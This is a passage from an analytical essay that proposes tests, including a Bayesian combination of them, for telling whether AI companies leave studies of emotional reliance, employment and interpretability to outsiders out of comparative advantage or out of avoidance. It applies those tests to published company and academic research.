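The grant amounts don't fit specialization very well either. In 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside alignment research, partly funded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. That was five times what it later offered for mental health. If outsiders had a comparative advantage in societal research, a company dividing the work efficiently would put most of its grant money there. But two programmes are too few to establish a pattern, and alignment research may cost more.

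Money is also the easiest thing for a rich company to give. A $50,000 grant costs OpenAI about as much as 21 days of AI agent use by its median researcher. Sharing conversation data or internal experiments on users could expose the company to much greater losses, though for some questions it would also help the researcher more than the grant.

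## How to tell specialization from avoidance

A company that gives a university $50,000 to study loneliness may want the work done well, or it may want good publicity. Much of what outsiders can observe about AI companies is ambiguous in this way. To tell specialization from avoidance, outsiders need to look for behaviour that is common under one motive and rare under the other. Seven tests can help distinguish the two to some degree.

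| Test | If the company specializes | If it avoids inconvenient topics |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | It studies questions that only its own data or models can answer | It leaves some of those questions alone too |
| Handover | It gives outsiders data, money and legal protection | It gives them little, or only money |
| Cheap studies | It does them, because they take almost nothing from its other work | It skips the ones whose answers could hurt it |
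| Exposure | The company that sells a product studies its effects most, because it has the best data | That company studies its effects least |
| Timing | Studies end when they are finished or when outsiders take over | Studies end around product launches and lawsuits |
| Bad results | It publishes bad results as often and as fast as good ones | Bad results come out late or never |
| Outside findings | It uses them, since it left the work to others | It attacks them or makes further studies harder |

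A company can also fail the inputs and handover tests out of indifference. If its managers have no interest in societal research, they may give outsiders nothing and ignore questions that only the company can answer. Failing these tests is therefore evidence against specialization, but not necessarily evidence of avoidance. To show avoidance, a critic has to compare topics or results that could hurt the company with similar ones that couldn't. The other five tests allow such comparisons.

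### Inputs, help for outsiders and cheap studies

A researcher could apply the inputs test by listing what each question requires, such as conversation logs or internal experiments, and checking which questions the company has published on. But a company with the only copy of an input may not be the best party to use it. If it has millions of conversations about divorce but nobody who knows how to study families, the efficient choice is to give a sociologist access. A company fails the test only if it neither does the study nor lets anyone else use the input.

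The list of inputs also goes out of date. Before large panels of volunteers existed, only OpenAI could make a good estimate of how often people ask ChatGPT about politics, but now Rutgers can too.

Anthropic (2026) nearly states the specialization position when it calls understanding AI's effects on society "too big a job for AI companies alone". A company that believes this should help the people who do the rest of the job. To apply the handover test, outsiders need to know how much help the company gives, on what terms, and whom it has turned down. They can often learn the amounts and sometimes the terms, but companies rarely publish whom they turned down.

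Grants to outside researchers could pay for valuable work, but they cost a rich company little, so sharing data and offering legal protection should count as stronger evidence of specialization. OpenAI's non-profit foundation pledged its first billion dollars of grants in 2026, partly for research on AI's economic impacts, according to Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle*. Anthropic has launched a $5 million programme for independent research on users' wellbeing, which also offers access to models and technical support.

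Refusals to share data can also be misleading, because a company may withhold conversations to protect its users. One check is whether it also refuses to share equally private data on subjects that are harmless to the company. If it gives researchers tables on how users discuss their marriages but not on how attached they are to the chatbot, privacy is a poor explanation for the refusal.

Comparative advantage isn't a good excuse for skipping a study that costs almost nothing. At the prices in the earlier example, a company could add one question to an analysis of 250,000 conversations for about $750 plus some of a researcher's time, without setting back any alignment project. Outsiders can use the categories in a company's published reports to see which questions it chose to ask.

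However, thousands of questions would take little work to study, and every company leaves most of them alone. A fairer test compares pairs of questions that take about the same work. For example, counting how often users thank a chatbot takes about as much work as counting how often they say they can't stop using it. If a company publishes a dozen counts like the first and none like the second, the work involved in the research doesn't explain the difference. The company might answer that lawyers would have to spend weeks on the second count, but they would need those weeks because the finding could hurt the company.

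### Exposure and timing

The exposure test works because the company with the most to lose from a topic often has the best data on it. Suppose five companies have similar staff and computing power, but only one sells a companion chatbot. That company knows the most about how attached people become to chatbots. It should publish the most on the subject if the companies divide work by comparative advantage, and the least if they avoid bad news.

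One such comparison isn't enough, because the exposed company would come last one time in five even if exposure had no influence on what companies study. If a different company were exposed on each of three unrelated topics, the chance of the exposed company coming last all three times would be 1 in 125.

The companies also differ in ways unrelated to exposure, such as the values of their staff and leaders. Delaney and colleagues left these values out of their analysis of incentives because it was unclear how they would affect the choice of topics. A company may also have a commercial reason to study a problem that only its competitors have. For example, a company that sells no advertising can gain customers by showing that advertisements in chatbots mislead people. Its papers on advertising would then not show that it is more public-spirited than competitors that publish nothing on the subject.

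For the timing test, outsiders need the start and end dates of studies and the dates of launches and lawsuits. They also need to know how many studies would end near a launch by chance. If a company has six major launches a year, the two weeks before and after each one add up to 24 weeks, or 46% of the year. Nearly half of its studies would end close to a launch even if the launches had no effect. Outsiders should therefore check whether studies of the new product end near its launch more often than studies of other subjects do.

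Strauss and colleagues describe OpenAI's gradual move away from evaluating systems in use. Gradual changes like this are even harder to interpret, because a shift over several years could result from new products, new staff, or new ideas about what matters.

A team's end is easier to date, but its cause can still be uncertain. Tech Brew (2026) relays a report by the newsletter Platformer that OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team. OpenAI created the team in 2024 to keep its development of very capable AI true to its mission of benefiting humanity. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, said that its research was "wrapping up" and that he would become "chief futurist".

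The closure is compatible with specialization, because a team that has answered its questions should close. But OpenAI could have described closing an inconvenient team in the same way. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know what the team had planned, what it finished, and whether anyone took over the rest.

### Bad results

Suppose a company finishes ten studies with good news and ten with bad news, then publishes nine of the first group and four of the second. Outsiders see 13 papers, 31% of them with bad news, and can't tell that the true share was 50%. To apply the test properly, they need a list of every study the company began.

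Lawsuits sometimes reveal part of such a list. In a case against Meta and other social media companies, lawyers for American school districts alleged that Meta had buried a 2020 study called Project Mercury. According to Meta documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). The lawyers say Meta then called off further work and blamed the findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee allegedly worried that keeping quiet would resemble what tobacco companies had done.

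Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company ended Project Mercury because the study's method was flawed. People who give up Facebook for a study may feel better simply because they expect to. LegalReader quotes Stone as saying that the project was a pilot to see whether Meta could overcome this problem, and that the attempt failed.

Stone's objection is reasonable, and in the same year Meta took part in a larger study designed to reduce the problem. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered 27% of them money to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, and the rest money to stay off for only the first week. Since everyone had agreed to give up the platform for a while, expectations should have affected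 both groups similarly.

The Facebook users who stayed away longer reported feeling slightly better. The improvement was 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effect for Instagram was 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

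Meta had agreed by contract that it couldn't block any of the larger study's results, so outsiders didn't have to guess whether it would allow an unwelcome one to appear. The researchers also submitted their analysis plan the day before Meta began deactivating accounts. We can't tell from this whether Meta ended Project Mercury because of the method or the findings.

A company can also delay bad news without blocking it. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of Meta's election studies, discussed the order of the papers in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023). Meta's researchers had recommended starting with the papers they thought least likely to find large effects. Those papers were also the quickest to finish, because they combined fewer kinds of data. The outside academics agreed to the order, and Wagner thought either the small expected effects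 or the speed could explain the recommendation. The paper on emotional state didn't appear until April 2025, more than four years after the experiment. The test should therefore compare how many good and bad results come out and how long each kind takes.

Someone also has to decide in advance which results count as bad, since even a finding about reduced hiring may attract customers. Careful reviewers may ask for more evidence before they approve a surprising result, but if so, they should ask for just as much when the surprise is good news.

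Who decides what to release is indirect evidence of how a company will treat bad results. According to Gizmodo's summary of a 2025 Wired report, OpenAI's chief economist reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who is known for damage control. Anthropic says its Societal Impacts team, which does research, had the final say on what data to share in its usage data pilot. A researcher has less reason than a public relations expert to hold back embarrassing results. But these arrangements are only evidence of each company's incentives, and a good manager in either position could approve the research.

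### Responses to outside findings

If a company leaves a topic to outsiders because they can study it more efficiently, it should want to use what they find. It might correct its product or offer data for a second study. A company that fears the topic is more likely to attack the research or close the researchers' accounts, as Facebook did to a team at New York University. Outsiders can look at what the company says publicly, whether it later changes the product, and whether critical researchers keep their access.

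Disputing a study isn't a bad sign in itself, since outside researchers make mistakes. A company may also try to control publication for an innocent reason, such as the worry about trade secrets that Stan describes. Quiet fixes are hard to interpret too, because a company may learn from a study but not want to admit fault.

Comparing how a company treats welcome and unwelcome findings helps distinguish specialization from avoidance. When the first election papers came out in 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said they added to evidence that its platforms' main features don't by themselves cause harmful polarization. The journal Science objected to this interpretation. Wagner agreed and told Hendrix that some of Clegg's claims went beyond what the papers showed. Meta had been strict about the limits of Project Mercury, so it should have been just as strict about research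 it liked.

Critics can also apply this test too broadly. Strauss and colleagues criticize Meta for allowing more explicit romantic role-play with its chatbots after Character.AI faced lawsuits over teenagers who had formed romantic relationships with chatbots. Meta's decision may have been bad, but a lawsuit against a competitor isn't a research finding about Meta's product.

### Combining the tests with Bayes' theorem

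Since each test can mislead, it makes sense to combine them using Bayes' theorem. We start with the odds that the company is specializing rather than avoiding the topic. For each observation, we multiply the odds by the probability of that observation if the company is specializing, divided by its probability if the company is avoiding the topic.

In an invented example, the probabilities are as follows.

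| Observation | If the company specializes | If it avoids the topic | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shares data with outsiders | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| It ends a study at a product launch | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

Suppose we start with even odds between specialization and avoidance. Learning that the company shares data raises the odds of specialization to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Learning that it also ended a study when a product launched multiplies those odds by a third, which makes them even again. The result is the same whichever fact we learn first.

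This calculation assumes that the observations are independent once we know the motive. Among companies that avoid the topic, those that end a study must be as likely to share data as those that don't, and the same must be true among companies that specialize.

The assumption could easily be wrong. A company that has just ended an embarrassing study might share some harmless data to improve its image. Suppose the probability that an avoiding company shares data after ending a study is 0.3 rather than 0.2. The probability of both events is then 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18, under avoidance and 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, under specialization. The probability that the company is specializing falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.18), or 40%.

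A link between the events could also favour specialization. A company might end its own study at launch because a university is taking over the work and needs the data. If 90% of specializing companies that end a study also share data, the probability of both events is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, under specialization, compared with 0.12 under avoidance if the events are independent there. The probability of specialization then rises to 60%. The same two facts can therefore be evidence for either motive, depending on how they are connected. To find out how they are connected, we would have to check whether the shared data covered the subject of the study that ended.

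Ignoring such links can also make people far too confident. If a company announces three data-sharing programmes and we treat them as independent evidence, the odds rise to 27 to 1, a probability of about 96%. If one executive's decision led to all three, they are closer to a single observation, and the probability is nearer 75%.

The numbers in the table are guesses. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a paper on applying this method to case studies, Fairfield and Charman (2017) warn that researchers can't specify such probabilities unambiguously. They think the method is still useful for finding exactly where scholars disagree.

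For example, a critic who thinks companies often share data for publicity might put the probability of sharing under avoidance at 0.4 instead of 0.2. Sharing then multiplies the odds of specialization by only 1.5, and the probability of specialization after both observations is 33% rather than 50%. The critic and a defender of the company would know that they disagree about how often companies share data for this reason, and they could look for evidence.

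### Mixed motives and unintended avoidance

The example also assumes that a company either specializes or avoids the topic, but many companies probably do both. We can add a third possibility, a company with mixed motives, and give each of the three a starting probability of one third. Suppose the mixed company falls halfway between the others, with a 0.4 probability each of sharing data and of ending a study at launch. The probability of seeing both is then 0.16 for the mixed company and 0.12 for each of the others. After both observations, the probability of mixed motives is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.12 + 0.12), or 40%.

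The two observations are mild evidence that the company is motivated by both specialization and avoidance, but they don't help us tell which motive it has if it has only one.

When both motives are present, it may be impossible to say which one caused the gap. Suppose a research director drops a study of teenagers because she needs the staff for alignment, but the legal department would have stopped it anyway. Removing either motive alone would not have saved the study. A more useful question is what would have to change for the study to happen. If a new law protected companies from lawsuits based on their own research, and several of them then began studying teenagers, legal risk had probably been holding them back. If they still did nothing, that would rule out only the simplest form of the avoidance argument, because they might also fear losing customers.

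Avoidance can also occur without anyone intending it. Suppose a study needs approval from three departments, each of which approves 95% of harmless studies and 80% of risky ones. If they decide independently, about 86% of harmless studies go ahead, but only about 51% of risky ones do. Yet each department approves most of the risky studies it reviews, and an investigator who read every email in the company would find no plan to hide anything.

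This is still avoidance, because the studies are missing due to what they might reveal. The exposure and cheap studies tests could detect it, since they compare companies' actions rather than anyone's intentions. Asking executives about their motives would not detect it, because they could honestly deny having avoided anything.

### Sharing for reputation and secret work

A company that shares data to improve its reputation can pass the handover test while keeping the most damaging data to itself. Wagner thought Meta worked with academics on the election studies mainly to make its research credible. Meta says in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence", but Wagner told Hendrix that Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and didn't let the academics invent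 new features to test.

Meta refused to give one team data on which individual users follow each other. After the journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used network data after all, because another team was working with a different kind of network data. Wagner, who spent more than 500 hours observing the project, couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Someone who reads only the published papers therefore has little chance of identifying the motive.

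Wanting a better reputation isn't a bad motive if it leads a company to share useful data. It becomes a problem when the company shares only what will make it look good. To detect this, outsiders would need to compare the data requests it granted with the ones it refused.

None of the tests can detect research that nobody outside the company knows about. The company may have kept it private for commercial or security reasons or, as Delaney and colleagues point out, nobody may have wanted the trouble of writing a paper. Employees may also be unable to mention the work. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports growing frustration among Google DeepMind's London employees over legally binding limits on what they can say.

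A company that studied a harm and fixed it without telling anyone looks the same from outside as one that never studied the harm, or one that studied it and hid the results. The tests based on inputs, cheap studies and exposure all depend on published work, so they would give the same result for all three companies, even though only the first did what users would want.

### Disclosures that would reveal motive

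Companies could publish a yearly list of the topics they have decided not to study, with reasons. Google DeepMind did something similar in its 2025 safety paper when it explained why it had left out structural risks. A reason such as "universities can do this better" is useful because outsiders can check it by asking which universities, and whether the company has given them the data they need. If the company has refused every request for data on the topic, specialization is no longer a believable explanation.

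A company could leave its most awkward topics off the list. To prevent this, an independent body could let outsiders propose topics and require the company to answer each proposal. Lawyers would probably make some answers vague, but a vague answer about one topic would stand out if the others were clear.

Registering studies before anyone knows the results would help more with the timing and bad results tests. European food regulation offers a precedent. Companies that want to sell a new food additive, pesticide or genetically modified crop must submit safety studies to the European Food Safety Authority. Since March 2021, the authority has had to publish those studies, except for parts that companies can justify keeping confidential, according to Food Safety News' *EU rules on risk assessment come into force; reviews continue* (2021). The change followed a citizens' petition about the weedkiller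 glyphosate.

Companies also have to notify EFSA of their studies. A notification includes the study's title and scope, its start and planned completion dates, and the names of the company and laboratory. When a company applies for approval, EFSA checks that the company gave notice of the studies in the application or justified not doing so.

With a similar register for AI, outsiders would know that the company in the earlier example had begun 20 studies and published 13, and they could ask about the other seven. They could also see whether a study that ended at a product launch had reached its planned completion date. If most of the unpublished studies were about products that faced lawsuits, and most had ended early, the pattern would be hard to explain by specialization.

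Under the food rules, a company needs approval before it can sell a pesticide. AI companies can launch most chatbots without submitting any studies, so a law or a contract would have to require them to register their studies. Nobody needs a record of the small experiments that technology companies constantly run on things like the colour of a button, so the rule could cover only studies of how a product affects people's health, work, relationships or political views.

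A register could also discourage research. If plaintiffs can use it to find evidence, a company may decide against a study it would otherwise have done in private. An independent body could reduce this risk by keeping new entries confidential for, say, two years, though a court might still demand them.

For the handover test, the most useful disclosure would be a record of every data request, including refusals and the reasons for them. The usage data pilot suggests this is practical, at least on a small scale, since Anthropic gave its partners a brief reason each time it removed or redacted a cluster. If a company refused requests about emotional reliance but granted equally sensitive ones about health, outsiders could see the difference without relying on anyone's account of the motive.

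A company could still keep a study secret by leaving it out of the register. An embedded evaluator could look for such omissions by comparing the register with the company's internal project list. METR's staff at Anthropic already have access to internal tools, but their job there is to assess catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would have to expand that job or bring in someone else.

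## The tests applied to three topics

Emotional reliance on chatbots is hard to study without company records, and a bad finding could help people suing the company. Economists can study employment partly from public and payroll data, and a bad finding is less likely to be used in court. Outsiders can do much interpretability research without company records, and its findings carry little commercial risk. If companies choose topics by comparative advantage, we would expect them to do the most research on emotional reliance and the least on interpretability, but we would expect the reverse if they avoid inconvenient topics.

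### What companies have published on emotional reliance

In spring 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use and a randomized trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the analysis, which used software to check more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Most of the heavy users rarely or never showed a given sign, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations.

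Over the three months, most of these users' conversations became less emotional or stayed the same, but a small group's became more emotional. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or events in those people's lives had caused the increase.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned people to nine groups, which differed in whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT, how expressive its voice was, and whether they discussed personal subjects, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Everyone had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. People who spent more time using it ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start.

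The trial doesn't show that longer use made people lonelier, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone having a bad month might have talked more for that reason. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness could have come from the season or the holidays. Only 981 of the 2,539 recruits finished, and anyone who quit because the conversations upset them is missing from the results.

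Even so, a company that only wanted to avoid bad news probably wouldn't have helped run this trial and published it. Outsiders still rely on the trial, and *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) treats it as the most direct evidence that people who get emotional support from AI come to prefer it.

In October 2025, two months after parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, the company published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users might be unusually attached to ChatGPT, 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the groups overlap. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

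OpenAI warned that small changes in method could move these figures a lot because the conversations are so rare. It published them together with a fix, an updated model. According to OpenAI's addendum to the model's safety documentation, the update gave about 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies in conversations that suggested emotional reliance, and the score on a test of such conversations rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. This fits the earlier calculation about legal risk, in which a company gains from studying a problem it can fix cheaply. But both results measure ChatGPT's replies, not whether users became less attached to it.

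OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, but it doesn't appear to have published a later estimate of how many users are affected. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports that a court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, but it gives no new estimate.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations and classified 2.9% as emotional, a category that included coaching and relationship advice. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. People's language usually became slightly more positive as they talked. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't studied whether such conversations made people dependent, and it didn't analyse individual users.

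Measuring the share of conversations on a topic can miss heavy use by a few people. If 290 of 10,000 conversations are emotional, they could come from 290 people who each asked for advice once or from ten people who each turned to Claude 29 times, and only the second pattern would suggest reliance.

Seven months later, Anthropic published research that did look for dependence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found signs of emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and of dependence in about 1 in 2,500, according to The Decoder. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counted users rather than conversations. Anthropic also found that conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs or decisions had become more common since late 2024, but couldn't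 identify why.

Google researchers Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that some harms build up too slowly to see in a single conversation, and they call for data that follow users over long periods. Google is one of the few organizations that could collect such data on a large scale. *Long-term Measurements* is a position paper, so it has no results on people who use Google's Gemini.

### What outsiders found without the logs

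The best evidence on loneliness now comes from outside the companies. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked whether participants were using ChatGPT on other devices, as Dolan (2026) explains in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*.

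Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That is enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being didn't measurably improve.

The effect is small and uncertain. Dolan points out that the researchers designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations. They also departed from their planned analysis, though the original plan gave similar results. Only 442 people answered the final survey.

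About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said that during the break they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. If practical use makes people lonelier by replacing such requests, a company can't find the effect by counting emotional conversations. For example, if someone asked ChatGPT how to fix a tap instead of asking a neighbour, the chat log wouldn't show that they had skipped the neighbour. An experiment is more useful than logs for this question, which weakens the inseparability position.

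The study was also cheap, with participant payments of at most about $40,000, less than half the largest mental health grant OpenAI has offered. OpenAI could easily run a bigger version. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 3,100 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, and OpenAI would know exactly how much each participant had used ChatGPT.

The senior researcher, Diyi Yang, runs the Stanford lab that took part in Anthropic's usage data pilot. The lab recruited its own participants to study how AI use affects people's social lives, instead of using Anthropic's data.

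Companion chatbots are harder to study this way. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People whose use was more intense or personal at the second survey tended to have lower well-being and spent less time with other people. But the researchers measured time with others and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Unhappy people may withdraw from their friends and then turn to a chatbot.

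Outsiders can also examine how chatbots treat people in distress. Besides its donated transcripts, *When Chatbots Accommodate* uses conversations from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. When users were distressed, the model asked fewer follow-up questions as the weeks went on. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes research on people who grieved after an update changed their AI companion's personality. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. Anthropic had left this problem out of its 2025 study.

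These studies all used volunteers, so they cannot reliably show how many users a problem affects or whether a new version of a model made it worse across a whole product.

### The verdict on emotional reliance

The companies do better on the inputs test than critics might expect. OpenAI and Anthropic used their own logs to study a subject that could embarrass them. The main gap is research that follows users for longer than a few months. OpenAI has already linked survey answers to conversations and tracked the same people over time, so it could survey a group of users now and repeat the survey in a year.

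OpenAI does poorly on the test of whether a company publishes studies that are easy for it to do. In 2026 it published the share of ChatGPT messages involving multimedia in 126 countries for April to June, but its only public estimate of emotional attachment seems to be from October 2025. Counting multimedia messages is easier than recognizing attachment, so the comparison is imperfect. But OpenAI had already worked out a way to estimate attachment and said it would keep measuring it, so it may well have newer figures.

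OpenAI also had good reason to measure again. As Gizmodo noted, OpenAI had announced in autumn 2025 that adults would be able to give ChatGPT more personality and use it for erotica, which could make people more attached to it. An innocent explanation is that OpenAI changed its definitions and didn't want people to compare figures that weren't comparable. It could solve that by applying both definitions to the same conversations and publishing the results.

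The evidence on exposure is mixed. Claude is less exposed than ChatGPT because Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic roleplay. Anthropic also published a follow-up, while OpenAI apparently didn't update its estimate. In 2025, however, OpenAI published the more ambitious research despite having more to lose. A proper test would include companies that sell companion chatbots, such as Character.AI and Replika, but nobody seems to have counted what they publish.

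The timing is ambiguous too. OpenAI released its estimates after the parents' lawsuit, which is hard to explain if lawsuits simply stop companies from publishing. It appears to have published no newer estimates since then, while more lawsuits have been filed, but outsiders don't know whether it ever planned regular updates.

The companies have given outsiders some help. MIT researchers worked on the 2025 trial, and Anthropic gave an Oxford team grouped data on how people feel while using Claude. OpenAI published the instructions for the classifiers (the software that looked for emotional signs) from its 2025 analysis. To see whether emotional conversations are becoming more common, outsiders could run these classifiers on chat histories that volunteers donate. This wouldn't reproduce the 0.15% estimate, because OpenAI used newer definitions for it.

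Specialization is a poor explanation for the remaining gaps, because only the companies can measure attachment across all their users. Avoidance probably affects what OpenAI updates more than what it is willing to study, but confidence in this should be low because the evidence is largely one missing update. The evidence of avoidance at Anthropic is even weaker.

### Employment

Outside researchers can count jobs without an AI company's permission. For example, they could compare the number of white-collar jobs with the number expected from an earlier trend. A shortfall could be a sign of AI's effects.

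An estimate like this depends heavily on the trend it assumes. Suppose a country has 50 million white-collar jobs and expects growth of 1% a year. After six years, the expected total is about 600,000 higher than it would be with expected growth of 0.8%. Even a correct trend wouldn't show what caused the shortfall, since higher interest rates or too much hiring during the pandemic could also have reduced recruitment.

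A Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen comes closer to isolating AI's effect. They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare employment by age in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the August 2025 version, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the less exposed ones. The researchers adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm, so a bad year at one employer shouldn't explain the result. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

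The Stanford team also used statistics that Anthropic had published about Claude to help separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell mainly where AI use looked more like handing tasks over. This is how specialization should work, with the company publishing data that only it has and outsiders combining them with payroll records it lacks.

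More detailed data from AI companies would improve such studies. An economist who wants to know whether AI reduces hiring needs to know when each firm began using it and how heavily. Published statistics describe tasks or countries but not particular employers, and some cover very short periods. The sample for the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index ran from 5 to 12 February, the week Anthropic released a new model (Anthropic, 2026).

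In a hypothetical example, firms that adopt AI in January cut their monthly hiring from 100 people to 80, while similar firms that don't adopt it go from 100 to 90. The drop of 20 overstates AI's effect, because hiring would probably have fallen by 10 anyway. An economist with only national data can't make this comparison. AI companies know when their business customers signed up, but those customers may not want that disclosed. A government statistics office could match customer lists to payroll records and publish only the averages.

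Companies have less reason to avoid studying employment than emotional reliance. A worker who isn't hired will struggle to show that a particular chatbot was responsible, and a study of job losses may attract customers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published unwelcome findings about jobs. The main counterevidence is the dispute over OpenAI's economic research.

We can therefore be moderately confident that specialization explains employment research fairly well. The companies publish statistics on AI use, while outsiders do most of the research on who has lost work. The explanation is imperfect because the companies also build economic forecasts that a university could produce. We should be less confident about OpenAI than about Anthropic until someone can check what OpenAI's economists wanted to publish.

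### Interpretability

Companies have done a lot of interpretability research, although universities seem well suited to it. Delaney and colleagues' count of papers ends in July 2024, so it is evidence about how companies chose topics up to that point rather than how they choose them now.

Companies have also shared their interpretability tools freely. Google DeepMind released a large set of them, Gemma Scope, in 2024, and Anthropic released software for tracing a model's internal steps in 2025. Neither release exposed anyone's conversations, so companies' greater caution with usage data isn't by itself a sign of avoidance.

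Companies that avoid research a plaintiff could use against them could still do plenty of interpretability research, because it rarely produces anything of that kind. But they might also do it out of enthusiasm, which may explain why Anthropic wrote most of the papers. The interpretability research is therefore evidence against strict specialization, but it doesn't show that companies avoid other topics. It also weakens the claim that companies are too short of staff for work that others could do.

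Companies most likely study interpretability because influential people there find it promising and because they want to understand their own models. Confidence in this explanation is moderate for the period up to 2024 and lower for 2026, since Google DeepMind has pulled back from some interpretability work.

### Side by side

| Test | Emotional reliance | Employment | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
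| Inputs | Companies used their logs, but rarely followed users for long | Fits specialization | Counts against specialization |
| Handover | Some help, but no access to follow users over time | Useful public statistics, but little on employers | Companies shared tools |
| Cheap studies | Leans towards avoidance at OpenAI | Little sign of avoidance | Uninformative |
| Exposure | Mixed, with too few companies | Too few companies | Uninformative, since the risk is low |
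| Timing | Ambiguous | No dates for unpublished studies | Ambiguous |
| Bad results | Some published, total unknown | Some published, OpenAI's record disputed | Few results count as bad |
| Outside findings | Too early to judge | Inconclusive | No clear evidence |
| Verdict | Some avoidance, low confidence | Mostly specialization, moderate confidence | Mostly researchers' interests, moderate confidence |

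The inputs and cheap studies tests were the most useful for telling the explanations apart, because outsiders can apply them to published work. The inputs test showed that companies do some of the research that universities could do. The cheap studies test revealed a possible case of avoidance in OpenAI's work on emotional reliance. A count of papers would miss it, because OpenAI has a respectable list of publications on the topic and the sign of avoidance is in their dates.

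The handover test was harder to interpret. Companies shared the most where sharing was safest for both their users and themselves. Privacy concerns and avoidance would produce much the same pattern, so it is hard to tell them apart without a record of refused requests.

The timing and bad results tests lacked a list of unpublished studies, and the exposure test needs more companies. The test based on outside findings may soon become more useful, because OpenAI now has an unwelcome result to respond to, from the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. OpenAI could repeat the experiment with a larger sample and publish whatever the result.
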